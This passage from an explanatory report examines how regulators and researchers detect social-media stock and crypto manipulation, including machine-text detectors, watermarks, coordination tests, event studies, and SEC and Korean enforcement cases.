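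Machine authorship is much weaker evidence, because honest investors use the same tools. Dawkins and colleagues stress that AI writing is not a problem in itself and helps people post in languages they do not speak fluently. They also warn that detectors may wrongly flag some groups of writers more often than others. It is also a mistake to trust a post because a person wrote it. Zhou and Zhan (2026) point out in *CrisisFake* that human authorship does not guarantee that a post is true.

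Suppose investors publish 10,000 posts about shares in a day, 3,000 of them with a language model's help, and ten of those 3,000 belong to a manipulation scheme. Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would leave the surveillance team with 3,000 posts to check, 2,990 of them legitimate, and real detectors are far from perfect.

### How detectors of machine-written text work

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word and usually picking a likely one, so its text tends to be more predictable than a person's. The detector runs a language model over the post and records the probability of each word. Fast-DetectGPT compares the logarithm of each probability with the average expected from the model's predictions at that point, then divides the sum of the differences by its expected standard deviation.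 The result is a kind of z-score, and a high one suggests a machine. Binoculars divides how improbable the text is under one model by how improbable that model's predictions are under a second model. This corrects for unusual subjects, which lower the probabilities any model assigns. A low ratio suggests a machine.

These methods need long texts. Suppose the words in a machine-written text are, on average, a tenth of a standard deviation more predictable than expected. Over N words the difference adds up to 0.1 × N, while the random variation grows only with the square root of N, so the z-score is 0.1 × √N. This gives a z-score of 2 for a 400-word article but only 0.5 for a 25-word post, and about 31% of human posts would exceed 0.5 by chance.

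Developers train a classifier on thousands of posts labelled human or machine, and it learns whatever separates the two. It can pick up patterns that nobody thought to look for, but it can also learn differences that exist only in its training examples.

A watermark is a statistical pattern that the model's provider adds as the text is produced. *TextSeal* (2026) describes how Google's SynthID-Text does this through a tournament, in which several layers of scoring, one after another, adjust the choice of each word. Readers notice nothing, but a detector that can recompute the scores will find that marked text scores higher than chance. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words) with a total score of S, the test is

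z = (S − N × μ) ÷ (σ × √N)

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation for unmarked text. Length matters here too. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) tested SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, with the threshold set to flag 1% of unmarked passages wrongly. The detector caught 39% of marked passages at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, and between 56% and 59% at 400 tokens. Most social media posts are much shorter than that. SynthID-Text also has a trained detector, but *TextSeal* found that it degraded sharply on unfamiliar kinds of text.

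Watermarks can identify machine-written text only if the model's provider applies them. They also don't distinguish legitimate uses from manipulation, so an engineer's machine-translated post would be marked in the same way as a machine-written post promoting a pump and dump.

### Results on short posts

Dawkins and colleagues took 11,000 tweets that people had written on contentious subjects and had four language models write tweets on the same subjects. They tested detectors on equal numbers of human and machine tweets, so guessing would be right half the time. GPTZero, a commercial detector, classified 94.5% correctly when GPT-4o wrote from a short description of the topic, but as few as 62% under other instructions. Human readers classified 61% correctly. Off-the-shelf detectors did much worse on tweets from models that the researchers had adapted to social media writing, and most were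 close to guessing.

Zhou and Zhan used posts about disasters, which, like market rumours, are short, factual and urgent. They started with 3,000 real posts and made a lightly proofread version of each. They also extracted the facts from each post and had an adapted version of the model Qwen2.5-7B write a new post from them, then a more emotional one.

*Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) had models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages, with finance forums among the English sources. It reports the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen machine post higher than a randomly chosen human one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

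| Evaluation | Models that wrote the posts | Detector | Result on single posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawkins and colleagues | GPT-4o | GPTZero | 62% to 94.5% correct |
| Dawkins and colleagues | GPT-4o | Binoculars | 50% to 57% correct |
| Zhou and Zhan | Qwen2.5-7B, adapted | OSM-Det, a classifier trained on social media | Flagged 39.0% of machine posts and 37.8% of human ones |
| Zhou and Zhan | Qwen2.5-7B, adapted | Binoculars | Flagged 1.8% of machine posts and 1.4% of human ones |
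| Zhou and Zhan | Qwen2.5-7B, adapted | Llama 3, asked to judge | Flagged 13.3% of machine posts and 19.2% of human ones |
| Trokhymovych and colleagues | Gemma 3n and Qwen3 | Fast-DetectGPT | AUC 0.68 |
| Trokhymovych and colleagues | Gemma 3n and Qwen3 | Classifier trained on similar imitations | AUC 0.96 |

At OSM-Det's rates, the team with 10,000 posts would get about 3,800 flags and catch four of the ten posts in the scheme. It would do about as well by picking 3,800 posts at random.

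Detection is difficult partly because a short factual message leaves little room for style. In 7% of Zhou and Zhan's sets, the machine's post was identical to the proofread human one, so no detector could tell the two apart. The models they used as judges are small and well behind the best now available, and a stronger model might do better on the other sets.

Retraining helped OSM-Det, though perhaps because it learned to rely on surface features such as links, hashtags and length. After Zhou and Zhan refitted its final layer on other disaster posts, it caught 28% of machine posts while wrongly flagging 1.7% of human ones. But a crude classifier that used only such features was better at telling the original posts from the plain machine versions, with an AUC of 0.78 against 0.73 for the refitted detector. When Zhou and Zhan removed most of those features and refitted the detector again,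 its AUC on that comparison dropped to 0.59. An exchange that trained a detector on a few hundred known promotions could likewise end up with one that mainly detects features such as hashtags.

Judging whole accounts works much better than judging single posts. The classifier in the table's last row had an AUC of only 0.72 on single posts from Fox8-23, a collection of real Twitter accounts run with language models that was not in its training data. When Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged its scores over each account's posts, the AUC rose to 0.99, and 20 posts per account were enough for about 0.97. If the errors are independent, averaging 20 scores reduces the random variation by a factor of √20, or about 4.5.

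Fox8-23 is an easy test, however. It predates current models, and its accounts were found because they had revealed themselves. Trokhymovych and colleagues expect detectors to struggle more with today's accounts, and the larger of their two models was already harder to detect. An account that has posted only three times also gives a detector very little to average.

### Similar words and similar meanings

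Text similarity is a signal of coordination whether or not a machine wrote the posts. For example, 20 posts about a share form 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs. If eight of the posts are near-copies of one another, they form 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 matching pairs. The similarity score is the proportion of pairs that match, 28 ÷ 190, or about 0.15.

The score depends heavily on what else is in the collection. The same eight posts among 100 would give a score of 28 ÷ 4,950, or less than 0.01. Looking for groups of matching posts is therefore more useful than relying on the average.

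A program can look for near-copies by listing the words in two posts, giving rare words more weight, and scoring the overlap from 0 for no shared words to 1 for the same words in the same proportions. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) used a measure of this kind to link accounts and found templates that several of them had posted. But "Boiler failure halts soda ash plant" and "Factory shut for months as heating system breaks" have no words in common, so eight accounts could make the same claim in different words and still score 0.

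Comparing posts by meaning solves much of this problem. A language model converts each post into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that posts with similar meanings get similar numbers even when they are in different languages. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested both approaches on data from 195 real Telegram channels covering the wars in Gaza and Iran. They added made-up campaigns, each written by a language model and spread over 5 to 20 channels, to their copy of the data and published nothing on Telegram. Because they knew which channels belonged to each campaign, they could measure what each detector missed.

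A search for identical text found copied campaigns perfectly but did no better than chance on the others. Comparing words did better on most reworded campaigns, with an AUC between 0.63 and 0.93. Comparing meanings reached an AUC of 1.00 on every campaign that posted heavily, including those that mixed English and Russian. Rewording claims with a model therefore doesn't defeat coordination detection in general.

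The detector did much worse on quiet campaigns. The AUC was still 0.87 or higher, but an analyst checking the ten highest-ranked channels would have found at most one campaign member. The others were honest channels that happened to resemble one another closely. To catch 80% of the members of the hardest campaign, the detector had to flag about 17% of the honest channels, including 29% of those that collect and pass on news reports. The financial equivalent might be accounts that repost company announcements. When a company reports record profits, fifty investors who don't know each other may write much the same thing within an hour.

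Adjusting for how much each account posts helps distinguish coordinated posts from ordinary ones. Antonakaki and Ioannidis divide the number of matching posts between two channels by the square root of the product of their total posts. Two news channels with 400 posts each and 20 matches would score 20 ÷ 400 = 0.05, while two small channels with 40 posts each and 16 matches would score 16 ÷ 40 = 0.4. Without this adjustment, their early tests ranked large news channels above the campaigns.

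The researchers also ran campaigns inside a simulated version of Telegram, where one language model wrote the ordinary posts as well. The ordinary channels were about 40 times as similar to one another as in the real data, and detection by comparing meanings scored only about 0.6. This suggests that coordinated posts will be harder to pick out as more honest investors write with AI. The simulation probably exaggerates the drop, because real investors use different models and start with their own ideas.

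Some of the simulated honest channels repeated a campaign's story after reading it, and the detector then flagged several of them as part of the campaign. Real investors persuaded by a campaign, like the alleged victims in the Ostin case, could be mistaken for conspirators in the same way.

### Coordination or coincidence

A more careful approach estimates how often unconnected accounts would behave this similarly by chance. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) measures how close together in time two accounts act on the same item, such as a link. It then generates 100 random versions of the timings, each preserving some ordinary pattern, such as the hours when each account is usually active. If the accounts act at least as close together in 2 of those 100 versions as they did in reality, the p-value is (2 + 1) ÷ (100 + 1), or about 0.03.

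A p-value of 0.03 sounds convincing for one pair of accounts, but 1,000 accounts make 499,500 pairs. Even if every account posted independently, about 15,000 pairs would have a p-value that low by chance. The researchers therefore look for groups in which many pairs have low p-values.

Tests for coordination that compare accounts' actual posting times with randomized ones depend on which ordinary pattern the randomized times preserve. If they preserve only each account's usual hours, people who all respond to a breaking story look coordinated. Another method draws the random times from the moments when everyone acted on that item, so a rush after an announcement counts as normal. Across 26 known influence operations, the choice of method changed the researchers' conclusions about how detectable most types of coordinated activity were.

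The study's search methods also returned unusually tight-knit groups even when they had failed to find the real operation. A tight-knit group is therefore weak evidence of a coordinated operation by itself.

Coordinated posts are easier to detect when different kinds of evidence are combined. With M independent signals of equal strength, the strength needed from each falls by a factor of √M, so four signals need only be half as strong as a single one. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026) compares each of several indicators with a shuffled network, then combines them. In practice the gain may be smaller because the signals are not always independent, since one piece of news can make people post at the same time, share the same link and say the same thing.

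### Signals outside the text

Some evidence does not depend on a post's wording. If thirty accounts opened on the same day all recommend one obscure share a week later, an analyst has reason to examine them. But new users also join a platform when a share becomes popular, so the dates alone prove little. Follower lists can show that accounts support one another, but *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) cautions that these open links may not be enough to reveal a group that is trying to stay hidden.

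Tests against accounts run by language models give mixed results. In Antonakaki and Ioannidis's experiment, a detector based on shared timing had an AUC of at least 0.95 when campaign channels posted almost simultaneously, but was close to chance when they did not. Shared links were an equally strong signal when the channels posted them, and no help otherwise. Citing earlier research, Trokhymovych and colleagues say that older tools that rely mainly on profile data and networks are ineffective against sophisticated AI-run accounts. They still expect such data to improve their own text classifier.

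Payment and device records may be the strongest evidence, but only the platforms hold them, and none of these evaluations used them. If one bank card paid for advertisements by ten supposedly unrelated investment advisers, rewording the advertisements would not change that record, and the card could lead investigators to a name they can compare with brokerage accounts. Somebody presumably paid for the advertisements in the alleged Ostin scheme. A shared device can be as innocent here as in brokers' login records, but an analyst can check it more easily than a resemblance between two paragraphs.

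### Hide-and-Shill

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Hide-and-Shill*, tried to detect manipulative crypto posts directly. Shilling means promoting an asset while hiding one's interest in it. They collected 100,000 Twitter posts and 600,000 comments, and added thousands of artificial examples written by a DeepSeek model. In a simulation, one program wrote promotions, others replied as followers, and a detector learned to use text, account data and prices to label the manipulative comments.

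Training on generated posts is sensible because collections of real schemes, like the one behind PumpSense, soon go out of date. Trokhymovych and colleagues provide some independent support. Their classifier, trained on imitations, scored 0.72 on single posts from Fox8-23, while OSM-Det scored 0.62.

Shi and colleagues reported that their detector had a precision of 0.90, a recall of 0.91 and an AUC of 0.93. A DeepSeek model trained to label posts without the simulation had an F1 score of 0.73, compared with 0.90 for the full system. The researchers also generated 1,000 "stealth" posts that avoided the usual promotional language, and the detector flagged 892 of them.

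There is good reason to doubt that these figures would hold for real campaigns. The stealth test contained only manipulative posts, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 1,000 out of 1,000. The same DeepSeek model wrote both the test posts and the artificial training examples, so the detector may have learned that model's writing style.

A more basic problem is that the researchers labelled some real posts as manipulative partly because the price or volume had surged, then gave the detector price data as an input. To some extent, the detector was reproducing the rule used to label the posts. Without price data or the raw text, its F1 score dropped from 0.90 to 0.78. The reward for a correct label also grew with the size of the price change, and was about 18 times as large after a 20% move as after a 1% move. But honest news moves prices too. In the simulation, manipulation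 always pushed the price up because the researchers had written that into the price formula.

The paper contains some careless errors. It cites a study of graphics in broadcasting for the claim that 73% of manipulative tweets have a neutral tone. It also gives the training time needed to reach 90% of the maximum reward as 1,200 episodes in one passage and 182 in another. These errors don't prove the main results wrong, but they are a reason to wait for someone else to reproduce those results.

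Shi and colleagues report no trial on a live market. They selected their real posts with 32 promotional keywords, such as "airdrop" and "100x return", so the detector was trained on a particular style of crypto promotion. Sun's report of a broken boiler contained no such language.

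## Matching posts to trades

To prove information-based manipulation, an analyst has to connect suspicious posts to well-timed trades, since neither is proof on its own. She establishes when each post appeared, measures how the price responded, works out who held a position before and after, and checks whether the same pattern occurs in other shares. Finally, she tries to show that whoever wrote the posts controls the account used for the trades. Anyone can attempt the early steps with public data, but the last one requires records that no single organisation holds.

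### Fixing the time of a post

A purchase ten minutes before a post may be preparation, while one ten minutes after it is more likely to be a reader's response. The analyst therefore needs to know when readers could first see the claim, which may be before the public post if the author told a private group first. When a post appears after trading ends, the analyst examines the price in the next session.

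Market data can also be misleading about when trades happened. On 29 November 2016, an author using the name SkyTides published an article on the investment website Seeking Alpha attacking Insulet, which makes insulin pumps. That day's figures showed a large increase in outstanding put options, which gain value when a share falls. Those figures run a day late, as Mitts points out in *Short and Distort* (2018), so somebody had bought the options on 28 November, before the article appeared, even though the increase looked like a response to it.

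For a popular share, the closeness in time of a post and a price jump is weak evidence that the two are linked. If people publish 40 evenly spaced posts about the share over an eight-hour day, any price jump will come within 12 minutes after a post. With 400 posts, which language models make cheap to produce, the gap shrinks to 72 seconds at most.

### Measuring the price response

An event study compares a share's actual return with the return that the analyst would have expected without the event. The difference is the abnormal return:

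AR = R − (α + β × M)

R is the share's return that day and M is the market's. α is the share's usual return when the market is flat, and β measures how strongly the share tends to follow the market. The analyst estimates both from an earlier period, which should end before the promotion began. Mitts used roughly the four months before each article, excluding the last week, and also adjusted for the returns of small companies, cheap companies and recent winners. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the daily abnormal returns.

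In this illustrative timeline, α is zero and β is 1.5, so the share normally rises 1.5% when the market rises 1%.

| Day | Event | Closing price | Share return | Market return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Trader buys 10,000 shares at $2.00 | $2.00 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tuesday | At 10 a.m. she posts a false story about a large contract | $2.40 | +20% | +2% | +17% |
| Wednesday | She sells all 10,000 shares at an average of $2.50 | $2.28 | −5% | −1% | −3.5% |
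| Thursday | The company denies the story | $2.05 | −10% | 0% | −10% |

The trader makes $5,000. If the share's daily abnormal return has a standard deviation of 4%, Tuesday's 17% is more than four standard deviations above zero. But the cumulative abnormal return for Tuesday to Thursday is only 3.5%, about half a standard deviation for a three-day period. An analyst who examined only the total would miss the scheme because the price had fallen back by Thursday.

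Real promotions can take much longer. *Fake News* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2019) examines 171 paid articles in which 20 authors knowingly gave false information about 47 companies. An industry whistleblower had exposed the articles through an undercover investigation, so the researchers did not have to guess which were false. Over three days, the fake articles raised abnormal trading volume by more than 50% compared with genuine ones. The smallest companies' share prices rose for months. The working paper gives the average gain as 8% over six months in one passage and 13% after about 60 days in another, but in both the gain disappeared within a year. Over periods that long, many other events can also affect a company's share price.

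Other researchers, however, found no statistically significant difference between the price reactions to fake articles and to a matched control sample, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Does Fake News Move the Stock Market* (2018). The disagreement may come partly from the choice of comparison, since a genuine article about a tiny company can also move its price. *Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction* reports that fake stories attracted significantly more attention than legitimate ones, but attention does not always lead to purchases.

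### When real news arrives in the same hour

Suppose the company in the timeline announces unexpectedly good sales at 10.20 a.m. on Tuesday, twenty minutes after the false post. The abnormal return is still 17%, but the analyst no longer knows how much of it the post caused. If sales news like this usually lifts similar shares by about 12%, with a standard deviation of 8%, the remaining 5% could easily be ordinary variation.

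Minute-by-minute prices help a little. If the share had risen only 2% by 10.20, when the sales figures were announced, the post can account for at most a 2% rise before the announcement, and possibly less, because someone may have leaked the figures. After 10.20, some buyers are responding to the post, some to the figures, and some to both. The trader still bought shares, made a false statement and sold. The announcement weakens the evidence that her post moved the price and gives her an innocent explanation for selling.

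This problem is central to a dispute over Mitts's research. He started with 14,730 Seeking Alpha articles from 2010 to 2017 that recommended betting against a share. After removing articles that closely followed earlier ones, he compared 1,720 pseudonymous articles about companies worth at least $2 billion with similar articles published under real names. Share prices fell by about 1% around publication in both groups. After the pseudonymous articles, prices recovered nearly a third of that loss between the second and fifth days.

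Options trading fitted the same pattern. Demand for put options on the pseudonymous authors' targets jumped at publication, then shifted to call options as prices recovered. Mitts concluded that the authors were probably trading on their own articles. He could not identify the traders, but argued that few people besides an author and the author's contacts would have known an article was coming.

The short seller Carson Block criticized the published version, Mitts's *Short and Distort* (2020), in *Distorting the Shorts* (Block, 2022). He divided the 1,720 articles into three groups: 359 whose writers had disclosed a short position, another 402 that appeared within ten days of a company's earnings announcement, and the remaining 959. Block found the fall and recovery mainly in the group near earnings announcements. Prices moved by only about a quarter of one percent around the remaining 959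 articles, which suggests that earnings news produced the pattern.

Block earns his living from short selling, and he says Mitts has consulted for companies that short sellers targeted, so each has a reason to favour his own conclusion. The objection about earnings is still serious, because Mitts matched the articles by company size, industry, volatility, hour of publication and other factors, but not by how close they were to an earnings announcement.

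Excluding articles published near earnings announcements gives a cleaner event-study estimate but may also discard many of the cases the study was meant to find. Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder (2025) analysed 125,475 crowdsourced financial articles and found that more fake ones appear in the days before quarterly results, when investors are paying attention and uncertainty is high.

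Block also argued that Mitts had hardly studied short sellers, since only 21% of the pseudonymous authors disclosed a short position. Mitts replied that some of the others could be lying. Brokerage records could settle the question, but neither side had them.

### AIMM: combining posts and prices

*AIMM* (Neela, 2025) describes a system that tries to compare posts with the market automatically. The system gives each share a daily risk score based on five components. Social volume is the number of Reddit posts about the share, and sentiment measures how positive they are. The bot component looks for accounts that post very often and in few forums. The coordination component counts pairs of posts with nearly the same words. The last component measures unusual trading volume or price changes.

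AIMM scales each component from 0 to 1, multiplies it by a fixed weight and adds the results. A score of 0.5 or more is "high", and a score from 0.2 up to 0.5 is "medium". The values in this example are illustrative.

| Component | Weight | Value | Contribution | Contribution if bots and coordination read zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social volume | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Sentiment | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
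| Bots | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Coordination | 0.20 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Market | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.71 | 0.47 |

In the last column, the day is no longer flagged "high", although there are just as many posts and the trading is just as unusual. This could happen with AI-written commentary, because differently worded posts may contain few near-copies. When both components are zero, the other three must average more than 0.83 to reach the threshold. Comparing posts by meaning, as some coordination detectors do, would probably recover part of the missing signal.

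A share that becomes popular without any manipulation could also score too high. With the maximum values for volume, sentiment and market activity, it would score 0.60 even if every post were independent. False bad news like Sun's would score too low, because AIMM counts only positive sentiment.

The evidence for AIMM is very thin. Neela tested it on 33 labelled ticker-days, each covering one stock on one day, and only three were positive cases, from the 2021 surges in GameStop, AMC and BlackBerry shares. The AMC label came from community sources, not an enforcement case. The nine normal days that Neela lists as examples are all for Apple or Amazon in 2024, and those shouldn't be hard to tell from GameStop in January 2021.

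Neela could not obtain Reddit's historical posts, so he generated synthetic social data to match published descriptions of the 2021 surges. Only the prices and trading volumes were real. If the descriptions mentioned excitement building before the peak, the synthetic data would contain it too, and the system's early warnings would partly result from how Neela made the data.

At the default threshold of 0.5, AIMM flagged none of the three positive days, although a separate prediction log lists all three as flagged at that threshold. At 0.2 it flagged all three with no false alarms, a result Neela calls "suspiciously good". In the abstract, Neela says AIMM flagged GameStop 22 days before its peak, but elsewhere in the paper he gives GameStop's highest score that month as 0.45, which is below the default threshold. He also chose the weights knowing what had happened to GameStop.

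On the GameStop data, a simpler rule using only prices and volume had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.65 for AIMM. Neela argues that AIMM's advantage is that it gives earlier warnings, which would be valuable if this held up with real posts. He presents the system as a prototype for deciding what analysts should examine first and says it needs testing on at least 100 labelled events. Like Korea Exchange's system, AIMM flags shares rather than people.

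### Positions before and after

To find out who profited, an analyst must reconstruct positions from trading records. A position is the opening holding plus purchases minus sales. The trader in the timeline went from zero to 10,000 shares and back to zero. An investor who had owned 500,000 shares for years and sold 10,000 on the same Wednesday would have an identical sale in the records but still own 98% of the original holding.

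The opening holding is often the hardest part to establish. Someone may have bought the shares before the stored records begin or, as with the associates in the Ostin case, allegedly received them without paying. Options also make it harder to work out what an author stands to gain. Suppose an author truthfully discloses that she owns 10,000 shares, but also holds put options on 20,000. If each option loses about 50 cents for every dollar the share gains, she has almost nothing to gain from a small rise, and she would profit from a large fall.

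Unlike most traders, company insiders must report their trades publicly under US rules. Using these reports, Kogan and colleagues found that insiders' trades tended to coincide with the fake articles and to benefit from the price changes, mainly at small companies. Their detailed example, taken from a lawsuit, is Galena Biopharma, one of the companies in the paid-article scandal. Promotional articles about Galena appeared from August 2013. In September the company sold new stock for $32.6 million, and in November it gave executives and directors options, at least a month earlier than usual. In early 2014, soon after the share price reached its highest point since 2010, seven insiders sold most of their holdings within four weeks for over $16 million. The price fell sharply when news of the sales came out.

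The Galena case also shows why an author's brokerage account may contain nothing useful. The writers were paid, and company insiders sold the shares. An investigator would need payment records to connect the writers to the insiders.

The researchers' later version, *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2023), focuses on what happened after the SEC's investigation became public. Trading volume in response to news on these platforms fell by 23.5% for small companies, even though much of the news was legitimate. This complicates any event study that spans a scandal, because the same kind of post may produce a weaker response afterward.

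For crypto, researchers can download individual trades without the traders' names. In *Detecting Pump-and-Dumps with Crypto-Assets*, Fantazzini and Xiao (2023) collected announcements of 351 pumps on the Binance exchange from 27 Telegram groups and examined trading from the day before each pump to the day after. Almost half of the pumps had abnormally high volume in the hour before the announcement. Fantazzini and Xiao infer that the organisers were probably buying, which is plausible, but the data cannot distinguish an organiser from a paying member with advance notice or a stranger who happened to buy early.

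Fantazzini and Xiao then trained a model to recognise that final hour from trades grouped into 30-second intervals. Its best version caught 99% of the intervals before a pump and correctly dismissed 93% of the others. About 2.6% of all intervals came before a pump, so these rates imply roughly 27% of the model's flags were right. It would also raise about 30 false flags per coin per day. The share of correct flags would be lower in everyday monitoring, because the study included only the three days around known pumps.

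### Patterns that repeat

A single purchase before a post could be luck, but an analyst who knows that one author wrote about several shares can search the trading records for a customer code that repeatedly appears on purchases before the posts and sales after them.

Suppose an author writes about 12 small companies in a year. For each post, 400 of the million active accounts bought the share in the preceding week and sold it within two days of publication. If these were all independent coincidences, about 11 accounts would fit two or more posts, but the chance of any account fitting three would be only about one in 70. Most of the author's followers would not fit the pattern, because they bought after reading the post.

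Specialists in tiny companies again make coincidences more likely. If half of the 400 matches each time came from a pool of 2,000 specialists, the analyst would need about seven matches before a coincidence among the specialists became unlikely.

In September 2025 a jury found Steven Gallagher liable for fraud and manipulative trading in a case brought by the SEC. Ryan (2025), in *Statement On Jury's Verdict In Trial Of Steven M. Gallagher*, says that he encouraged his Twitter followers to buy stocks he already held, then sold while he was still recommending them. He did this with more than thirty very small companies and made over $2.6 million, according to the law firm Pryor Cashman's *Your Word Is Your Bond*. He could perhaps have explained one badly timed sale as a change of mind, but that explanation is implausible when the same pattern repeats across more than thirty stocks.

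To test for repetition, the analyst must know that the posts have the same author. Mitts found stylistic evidence that some pseudonymous authors took new names after readers stopped trusting them. Rewriting posts with a language model would presumably blur that evidence, so one person may have written twelve posts that seem to come from twelve unknown people. In that case the analyst has to start with the trades, and has many more combinations to check and more coincidences to rule out.

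### Connecting the author to the account

Matching posts to trades is simplest when the author is publicly known. Andrew Left, the founder of Citron Research, regularly discussed shares on television and social media. In June 2026 a federal jury convicted him of securities fraud for trading against the position he presented to the public, according to the Justice Department's *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market*. Prosecutors already knew who had made the statements, so they only had to find out what he had done in the market.

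Even then, the price response was open to dispute. Bloomberg's *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers* reports that, after the verdict, Left said it was inconceivable that he could have moved the shares of such massive companies. An event study can test that objection, but the answer may remain uncertain for a large company with a lot of daily news.

When an author uses a pseudonym, the main difficulty is that the platform's records and the broker's records have no common identifier. The platform has a username and perhaps an email address, a telephone number, login addresses and payment details. The broker has a legal name, a taxpayer number, a bank account and the trades. Researchers can match posts to the market as a whole because posts, prices and volumes are public. To match posts to one person's trades, an investigator needs both sets of private records and a detail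 that appears in each.

A shared telephone number would be strong evidence. Weaker details can also identify someone when combined. Suppose a broker has two million customers and the platform's records contain a name that one person in 10,000 has. That leaves about 200 customers. If one in 100 of them lives in the right city, two remain. If one customer in 1,000 bought the share in the week before the post, the expected number of people who fit all three details by chance is 0.002. The calculation assumes that the details are independent, that the author used a real name, and that the investigator has asked the right broker.

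The platform can connect a pseudonym to its author more easily than anyone outside it. Mitts argues that because sites like Seeking Alpha control this link, they are well placed to act against repeat manipulators. A site could close an author's accounts without publicly naming the author, which would protect honest pseudonymous writers. But it cannot see whether the author traded, so it would have to rely on false statements and price reversals alone, and might mistake an honest analyst who made several errors for a manipulator.

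No authority is known to routinely match platform account records with brokerage records, though one could do so without announcing it. In the known cases, investigators matched the records after they had a suspect or a suspicious share, as the Chinese regulator did with Sun. Korea's July 2026 plan comes closest to broader matching, but the authorities were still seeking access to communications records, which they may need to identify who wrote the posts.

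## Going from an alert to a warning, a halt or a legal case

After an alert, an authority can ask the company for a statement, warn investors or suspend trading without knowing who wrote the posts. It can also refer the case for investigation or seek a penalty, but investigators eventually need a suspect.

| Step | Evidence needed | Harm if the suspicion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the company for a statement | A claim or price move that the company might be able to explain | Small, unless news of the question alarms investors |
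| Warn investors | Heavy promotion and an unusual price rise | Holders of an honest company's shares may lose money |
| Suspend trading | Reason to suspect manipulation of the share | Nobody can sell, including people who need the cash |
| Refer the case | Trades or posts that give investigators somewhere to start | Innocent people may spend months under investigation |
| Fine or prosecute | Proof of each part of the offence | An innocent person loses money, reputation or liberty |

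### Asking the company and warning investors

A company can settle some rumours within an hour. The soda ash producer, for example, knew whether its boiler had failed. But if a post only predicts that a share will triple, it contains no factual claim for the company to confirm or deny.

The company's managers may also be part of the scheme. Korea Exchange reported 98 suspected cases to the Financial Services Commission after reviewing unusual trading in 2025. According to DigitalToday, 58 concerned insider dealing, 18 fraudulent trading and 16 price manipulation. Company insiders had a role in 14 of the 18 fraudulent-trading cases, but in only a quarter of the price-manipulation cases. These are small numbers, and the exchange chose which cases to report. Even so, an analyst shouldn't close a file just because the company says nothing is wrong.

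Korea Exchange's public cautions about heavily promoted shares are the mildest of three levels of market alert. At the two higher levels, "warning" and "risk", the exchange restricts buying on credit and can briefly halt trading in the share. The levels depend mainly on how far and how fast the price has risen, so the exchange can act before anyone has decided whether a crime took place. It can also warn investors without accusing anyone, by stating facts that are true whether or not there was a crime, such as "This share has risen 60% in three days, and many people have reported spam about it".

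### Suspending trading

Section 12(k) of the US Securities Exchange Act lets the SEC suspend trading in a share for up to ten business days. The SEC suspended trading in 14 foreign companies listed on Nasdaq or the New York Stock Exchange between 26 September 2025 and early February 2026, according to Securities Lawyer 101's *Latest SEC Trading Suspensions Should Be a Wake Up Call* (2026). In every case, the SEC suspected that unknown people were manipulating the shares through social media.

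One of the first was QMMM Holdings, a Hong Kong advertising company. The Daily Hodl (2025) quotes the order, which cites recommendations "made to investors by unknown persons via social media" that "appear to be designed to artificially inflate" the share price. An order worded this way doesn't have to identify the posters, establish that they traded, or determine whether a person or a language model wrote the recommendations.

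The SEC announced the QMMM suspension on Friday 26 September, and trading stopped the following Monday. The shares had opened at $14.95 on 9 September, when the company announced a plan to hold $100 million in cryptocurrencies, and peaked at $303 that day. They were at $119.40 when trading stopped. The suspension protected people who might have bought at that price, but anyone who had bought at the peak had already lost about 61%. The crypto plan makes it harder to tell how much of the rise came from the posts.

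Later SEC orders gave similar reasons. The SEC suspended trading in Empro Group until 22 October 2025, and Nasdaq asked the company for information, according to *SEC suspends trading of Empro Group shares* (2025). MDF Law's *SEC Suspends Trading in TechCreate Group Ltd. over Social Media Posts* reports that the SEC issued its TechCreate order on Sunday 1 February 2026, to take effect the next day.

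The SEC has suspended trading over online promotions before. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Halts Trading in 15 Firms Due to Social Media Activity* (2021) reports that it suspended trading in 15 companies in one day in February 2021. But none of them had recently filed information with the SEC or with OTC Markets, where their shares were quoted, which gave the SEC a second reason to act. Suspending trading in a company listed on a major exchange may affect many more investors who bought for ordinary reasons.

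The evidence needed for a suspension depends on how much good it can still do. Let p be the probability that someone is manipulating the share, B the loss a suspension would prevent if so, and C the harm it would do if not. Suspending trading is worthwhile when

p > C ÷ (B + C)

If B is $5 million and C is $2 million, the SEC should suspend trading when p is above 29%. If it waits until most of the victims have bought, B might fall to $1 million, which would raise the threshold to 67%. A late suspension therefore needs stronger evidence than an early one. An early suspension can also leave the manipulators holding shares they had planned to sell.

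### Referring the case

In Korea, the exchange reviews suspicious trading before passing cases to the authorities. On 30 July 2025, the exchange, the Financial Services Commission and the Financial Supervisory Service opened a joint response team at the exchange. The Financial Services Commission's *FSC-FSS-KRX Launch Joint Response Team to Root Out Stock Market Manipulation* (2025) says that this removed the divisions between the three bodies in location, information and jurisdiction.

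The exchange used the team to cut its fast-track reviews from six months to three. The shorter reviews give investigators a better chance of reaching records and witnesses while they are still available, but they are still too slow to protect anyone who buys during a one-week promotion. The major cases for 2025 averaged 16.1 suspects each. If every suspect used two brokers and two online platforms, investigators would need more than 60 sets of records for an average case.

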